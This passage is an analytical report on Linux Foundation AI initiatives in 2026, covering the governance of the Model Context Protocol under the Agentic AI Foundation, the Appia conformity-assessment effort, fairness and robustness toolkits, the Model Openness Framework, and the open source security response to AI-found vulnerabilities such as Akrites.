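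Two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, rank above the Core Maintainers. The Model Context Protocol governance rules allow them to veto any decision and to appoint or remove Core Maintainers. The rules give these roles to individuals rather than companies, but both Lead Maintainers work for Anthropic. Delimarsky became a Lead Maintainer in April 2026, four months after the donation. Of the six other Core Maintainers, Carleton also works for Anthropic, Clare Liguori for AWS and Nick Cooper for OpenAI. Cooper also sits on the AAIF's governing board, which controls the money.

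Anthropic's employees can't change the governance rules by themselves. Only Lead Maintainers can propose an amendment, but it needs approval from two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and from LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company.

### Is it pay for access?

The day after the AAIF launched, its fees came up on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. Melvin Carvalho wrote that it "looks like a pay for access model" and wondered whether there was room for a royalty-free standards effort to complement it. Joshua Cornejo (2025) replied that the W3C and the Eclipse Foundation, another host of open source projects, also charge fees, mostly to pay their administrative staff.

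Cornejo is right that dues are normal, but Carvalho also complained about what the most expensive membership buys, and that complaint fairly describes the AAIF's board and Technical Committee. Platinum members get their board seats without being elected. All eight places are taken, so a ninth company can't currently get the same voice at any price, which is arguably worse than pay for access.

The power to admit projects matters most because the AAIF's backing could help make a standard the default choice. At least six of the ten projects came from Platinum members: two each from Anthropic and OpenAI, and one each from Block and Google. The companies that review proposals therefore often review their own or one another's. They have also admitted projects from other companies, including OpenEnv from Hugging Face, a Silver member at the launch, and OpenSandbox from Alibaba.

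A donor can also benefit from a standard's design. OpenAI based Open Responses on the interface that developers already use to reach its models. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* that this makes it easy to move software from OpenAI to other providers "and vice versa". Competitors have a better chance of winning OpenAI's customers, but they have to adopt a format that OpenAI designed.

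The objection is much weaker for MCP itself. Anyone can use the specification for free, and its Apache 2.0 licence includes patent rights from contributors, which answers much of Carvalho's point about royalties. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reports that the Technical Committee also records its fortnightly meetings and lets anyone watch, but this does not give viewers a vote.

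Paying for membership doesn't always bring much influence. In *A Stronger Voice*, a post on the AAIF's blog, Pineda (2026) wrote that many members wanted to contribute their expertise but that the route to doing so "stayed foggy". Pineda attributed this to the foundation being new.

Anthropic's veto seems to limit MCP's neutrality more than the dues do. Anthropic has the veto because its employees created the protocol and still lead it, and it would presumably keep it even if it paid no dues. The open licence is the main protection against misuse of the veto. If Anthropic's maintainers blocked something the rest of the industry badly wanted, other companies could copy the specification and continue it under another name, as happened with Terraform and Redis. But a split would reduce MCP's value, much of which comes from everyone using the same version.

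### What neutral hosting changed

Nalley's best example of a benefit is MCP Apps, an extension released on 26 January 2026. It gave MCP its first official way for a tool to return an interactive display, such as a form or a dashboard, that the user can operate inside the conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed the extension together from OpenAI's Apps SDK and MCP-UI, a community project. ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Visual Studio Code added support for it.

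Nalley wrote that MCP's move to the AAIF had made this collaboration possible, but the dates make that doubtful. The extension came out only seven weeks after the AAIF's launch, so the work had probably begun earlier, and OpenAI had been supporting MCP in ChatGPT while Anthropic still owned it. The expectation that MCP would move to a neutral organization may have made OpenAI more willing to put its own design into a competitor's protocol, but the two companies didn't strictly need it to work together.

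The specification of 28 July 2026 made a bigger technical change. Previously, the exchange described above began with an extra step in which the client and server agreed on a version of the protocol. The server could then issue a session number, which the client had to repeat in every later request. This was awkward for a company running copies of a server on many machines, because a request failed if it reached a machine that didn't recognise the session. Under the new specification, each request carries all the protocol information the server needs, so any copy can answer it. The release also set formal rules for optional extensions such as MCP Apps, which keeps the core of the protocol small.

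The AAIF can't take much credit for this either. *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release*, a 2025 post by MCP's maintainers that modelcontextprotocol.info copied, describes a working group already trying to make it unnecessary for servers to remember earlier requests. The maintainers also still set the timetable. In November 2026 their roadmap gave 30 March 2027 as the target for the next specification, replacing an earlier target of December (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

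Use of MCP has kept growing. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP software kits, about four times the figure at the time of the donation. Downloads are a rough measure of use because automated systems fetch the same software repeatedly. Agents were also spreading quickly regardless of the donation. Nobody seems to have compared MCP with a similar protocol that stayed with its inventor, as Yue and Nagle did for PyTorch and TensorFlow.

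The clearest change so far is therefore legal. Anthropic can no longer withdraw the MCP name or rewrite the project's rules without the Linux Foundation's agreement. Anthropic's competitors seem to value that assurance, and the best sign is probably Google's decision to put A2A beside MCP. But A2A had already been at the Linux Foundation for fourteen months, so this was a smaller step for Google than donating it in the first place.

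## What does it do about the risks of AI?

On 17 June 2026 the Linux Foundation launched the Appia Foundation to write criteria for checking whether an AI system meets the laws, standards and contracts that apply to it. This kind of checking, called conformity assessment, is routine for electrical goods. Dawson (2026) notes in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* that fire insurers helped set up Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test them. AI already has standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation should manage it, but it's often unclear what evidence a company would need to show an assessor that a particular system meets them.

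### How Appia is meant to work

Appia's specifications have two layers. "Requirements and Guidance" covers what a company or system has to do, and "Assessment Enablement" covers how someone can check whether it does so. If the first layer required a lending system not to discriminate, for example, the second would need to explain which tests to run and which records to inspect.

Most AI products contain parts from several companies, so Appia also wants them to reuse one another's evidence, which it calls "evidence pass-through". Take a bank that wants AI to help its staff decide on loans:

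1. A model maker trains a general language model. It shows that it meets the criteria for the parts it controls, such as the model's security and its testing for discriminatory answers.
2. A software firm builds a loan-review product on the model. It relies on the model maker's evidence and adds its own about the product, perhaps from tests on past applications.
3. The bank relies on both sets of evidence. It only has to show how it uses the product, including whether staff check the recommendations and how a rejected customer can appeal.

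Each company remains accountable for its own part, and the bank doesn't have to test a model that it did not build.

This only works if the evidence is still valid when it reaches the bank. The software firm might retrain the model on loan data and undo some of the behaviour that the model maker tested. The model maker might also replace the model a month after the bank's assessment. Dawson, who writes for the AI insurer Armilla, acknowledges that AI systems can change after deployment and behave differently from one use to another. Appia will therefore need rules for when a change makes old evidence useless, and these may be harder to write than the criteria.

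The Appia Foundation's FAQ describes conformity with its specifications as "a technical result, not a legal status", so regulators and courts still decide whether a company has met its legal duties. Appia does not make law, set legal thresholds or carry out assessments. Its steering committee has left open whether Appia will run its own certification schemes.

So far, little exists that could be used for an assessment. A white paper accompanied the launch, and Nemko Digital (2026), part of a testing and certification group that helped found Appia, listed detailed specifications for August, but they do not appear to have come out by early December. However, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The bank in the example would face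 the earlier date, because the Act treats credit scoring as high-risk.

A related project, TRACE, joined the Linux Foundation in August 2026 with support from AMD, Intel and Microsoft. The Linux Foundation describes it as a specification for "hardware-attested" evidence about AI agents, meaning that the computer's own hardware confirms what ran on it. This could help when models change after an assessment, but a record of which software ran doesn't show that the software made good decisions.

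### Companies writing their own tests

Appia's members, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, write the specifications that assessors may later use to judge these companies' own models and platforms. This gives the companies a reason to prefer criteria they already meet. Ann O'Leary of OpenAI said at the launch that Appia could turn "emerging frontier AI practices" into technical standards. OpenAI and its competitors developed most of those practices for themselves.

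Other members have their own interests. Nemko sells assessments, so it gains if more customers ask for them. According to the FAQ, some Appia specifications could later become international standards, which would give the companies that wrote them more influence than they would have through a voluntary document.

There are good reasons to involve the industry anyway. Model makers know things about their systems that outsiders don't, and criteria written without them could be impossible to test. Dawson argues that assessments "cannot be developed in isolation from the market they are meant to serve". Insurers have to estimate how likely a failure is and what it would cost, and Dawson thinks they can't get those estimates from benchmark scores or a company's written policies.

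The membership also provides some check on the model makers. The Linux Foundation (2026) named 13 initial members, and several, including Mastercard, Siemens and Ericsson, use AI in their own products and services. They have a reason to want demanding criteria because they would suffer if a supplier's evidence turned out to be worthless. Armilla has a similar reason, since it would have to pay insurance claims.

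But nobody on the list represents the people whose loan applications an AI system might reject. Appia plans an advisory board for academia, government and civil society, which would help, particularly if the board publishes its objections. However, advisory boards normally have no vote, and Appia's members have already started drafting. Dawson calls the process "independently governed", which is fair if it means that no single company is in charge, but the process is not independent of the industry as a whole.

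### Tools for fairness and robustness

The Foundation did most of its earlier work on trustworthy AI at LF AI & Data, its general home for AI software. A Trusted AI Committee there brought together companies such as IBM, Orange and Tencent. It drew up eight principles, including privacy, explainability and accountability, and looked for software that could put them into practice.

IBM contributed three toolkits in 2020. One of them, AI Fairness 360, measures bias and includes methods meant to reduce it. If a model approves 60% of men's loan applications and 42% of women's, the ratio between the two rates is 0.7, below the 0.8 that US employment regulators use as a rough warning sign. One method, reweighing, changes how much each past decision counts in training. Approved women and rejected men count for more, so that approval no longer depends on sex in the weighted data. The model can then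 learn from it without simply copying the old pattern.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox attacks models to test how easily they fail. For example, it can make small changes to an image that cause a model to misidentify it, or plant bad examples in the training data. The third toolkit, AI Explainability 360, helps people understand why a model gave a particular result.

These tools are useful to engineers, but nobody has to use them. Users also still have to make the hardest choices, such as which definition of fairness to apply. Equal approval rates and equal error rates are both reasonable definitions, but a model often can't satisfy both. Appia goes further and tries to settle what counts as a pass, at least for particular uses.

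### What counts as an open model

Companies often describe a model as open when they have released only its weights, the numbers it learned in training. LF AI & Data's Model Openness Framework, published in 2024, sorts models into classes by how much else has been released. Matt White and Ibrahim Haddad, who have both led the PyTorch Foundation, were among its creators. Each class includes everything in the class above it in this table, and the components need suitable open licences.

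| Class | What the developer releases |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | The final weights, the model's design, a technical report, test results, and descriptions of the model and its data |
| II, Open Tooling | Also the code for training, testing and running the model, and the data used to test it |
| I, Open Science | Also the training data, the code that prepared it, a research paper and saved versions from during training |

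The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source software, took a different approach in October 2024 with a pass-or-fail definition of open source AI. To pass, a developer must release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, including the code used to process the data. The developer doesn't have to release all the training data, but must describe it well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

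A Class III model fails the OSI's test because its training code can stay secret. A Class II model comes closer but can still fail, because the framework requires data preparation code only in Class I. Meta called its Llama models open source, but their licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The models don't meet the OSI's definition, and the licence also keeps their weights from qualifying for Class III.

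Critics of the OSI, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, objected that nobody can fully study or rebuild a model without its training data. The OSI replied that developers often can't legally share data such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would exclude almost every useful model. The framework partly avoids this argument by giving credit for each level of release. That seems more informative than a yes or no, although a company can still advertise a Class III model as "open" to customers who may not check its class. Developers also grade their own models, and outsiders can challenge the result.

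### More flaws than maintainers can fix

AI has also caused a more immediate problem for open source projects, because it finds software flaws faster than people can repair them. At first, maintainers mostly complained about poor AI-generated bug reports. A flood of these led Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool cURL, to end its paid rewards for bug reports in January 2026.

The security reports got much better that spring, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, and the main difficulty became the number of real flaws. The team behind the encryption library OpenSSL said its monthly reports and enquiries had risen from around nine to roughly 70 (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). In May, Torvalds called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using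 the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

Two parts of the Linux Foundation already worked on security. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) produces guidance and tools, and Alpha-Omega funds audits and engineers. In March 2026 Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million for the two to manage, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). That is about one and a half times the Foundation's kernel budget for 2025.

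Several of these donors sell the kind of AI that is producing the reports. Stormy Peters of AWS acknowledged this in the announcement, but argued that the same models could help with the repairs. In the same announcement, Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, warned that grants alone would not solve the problem and said that OpenSSF had people who could help maintainers sort through the reports.

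Since May, Alpha-Omega has also paid for security engineers to work inside open source communities, including those of the Linux kernel, Rust and PHP. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* explains that these "Security Engineers in Residence" confirm a flaw before reporting it to maintainers and then help to fix it. This is probably a better use of money than more scanning. Varun Badhwar of the security company Endor Labs said in June that developers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed flaws found in recent months.

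### Akrites

The Foundation's largest response is Akrites, which it announced on 25 June 2026 with backing from AI companies, banks and security firms. Alpha-Omega is providing the initial funding. The Linux Foundation (2026) describes a shared team that coordinates reports of flaws in confidence, works with a project's maintainers on one fix, and manages the public disclosure. Maintainers would hear from a single partner instead of from five companies that had each found the same flaw.

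Akrites also plans to help operators of critical infrastructure install fixes before attackers can exploit the flaws. Banks and power grid operators need that time because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. But if some organisations get a fix early, everyone else stays exposed for longer while more people know about the flaw. Smaller users therefore have a large stake in who gets early access and whether paying members do.

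Some developers worried about losing control. A participant on the oss-security mailing list had heard that Akrites would declare itself "maintainer of last resort" and publish its own version if a project was too slow. David Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that it would take this role only when a critical package has no active maintainer. The announcement supports Wheeler. People could still disagree over who counts as active, such as a volunteer who answers emails but hasn't released a new version in two years.

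Akrites was due to start accepting reports in September, according to Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. Poireault's later article counts at least five such efforts announced within about two months, including one from FINOS, the Linux Foundation's finance group. A third Foundation effort, the Open Secure AI Alliance, started at Nvidia and had moved to the Foundation by early September. *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) treats one company's dominance as the weakness of the original arrangement. The US government is also building a clearinghouse for flaws. Having three of the five coalitions at the Foundation should make it easier to avoid duplicate work, but having fewer coalitions would be simpler still.

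### What the 2026 surveys found

Two surveys from the Foundation's research arm suggest that security reports are only part of the extra work. In October 2026 the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* put low-quality "AI slop" at 25% of incoming pull requests (changes that contributors propose to a project's code), and at 31% for large projects. Some 59% of maintainers, and 69% of those on large projects, reported that contributions had grown since generative AI arrived.

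The 25% is a survey estimate, not a count of pull requests, and people may disagree about what counts as slop. The Foundation's headline claim that AI halves coding time may also be overstated. Its summary gives productivity gains of "up to 50%", but someone who gets 50% more done per hour saves a third of the time, not half. Red Hat, which sells open source software, sponsored the study.

The Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* reports that AI coding tools sped up companies' security development by 17%, but false alarms from scanning tools raised workloads by 30%. Three in five teams were releasing code faster than they could review its security. Teams with formal AI policies and dedicated security staff felt better prepared, though companies that take security seriously may simply be more likely to have both. The study's data are public, so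 other researchers can check the results.

In November, OpenSSF published a guide to finding and fixing flaws with AI and joined MOSAIC, a group that coordinates AI security standards, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources*.

### Frontier models

The Foundation's work addresses risks that companies already want to reduce: failing an audit, running vulnerable software, or buying products that don't work together. The agent standards help products work together, and the Agentic AI Foundation has its own groups on security and identity. None of these programmes determines whether a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is safe to train or release.

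OpenAI relies on arrangements outside Appia for most of its work on AI risks. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia as a way to make assessment practices compatible between organisations and countries. For tests of dangerous capabilities, the company cites its partnerships with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it manages the most serious risks under its own Preparedness Framework. Appia could eventually make results from such tests easier to compare, but it has no power to stop a model's release.

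The Foundation's position on openly released models is clearer from its affiliations than from its technical work. It was a founding member of the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched in December 2023 to promote open AI. The Alliance opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models, because it expected the bill to discourage open releases. The governor vetoed the bill. Membership doesn't commit the Foundation to everything the Alliance says, but the Foundation's business is open source, so it has a clear interest in keeping such releases legal.

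The Model Openness Framework measures how complete a model's release is, not how dangerous the model is, so it doesn't help with the risks of AI. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would qualify for Class I, the most open class, if its developer published everything, and nobody could recall the copies afterwards.
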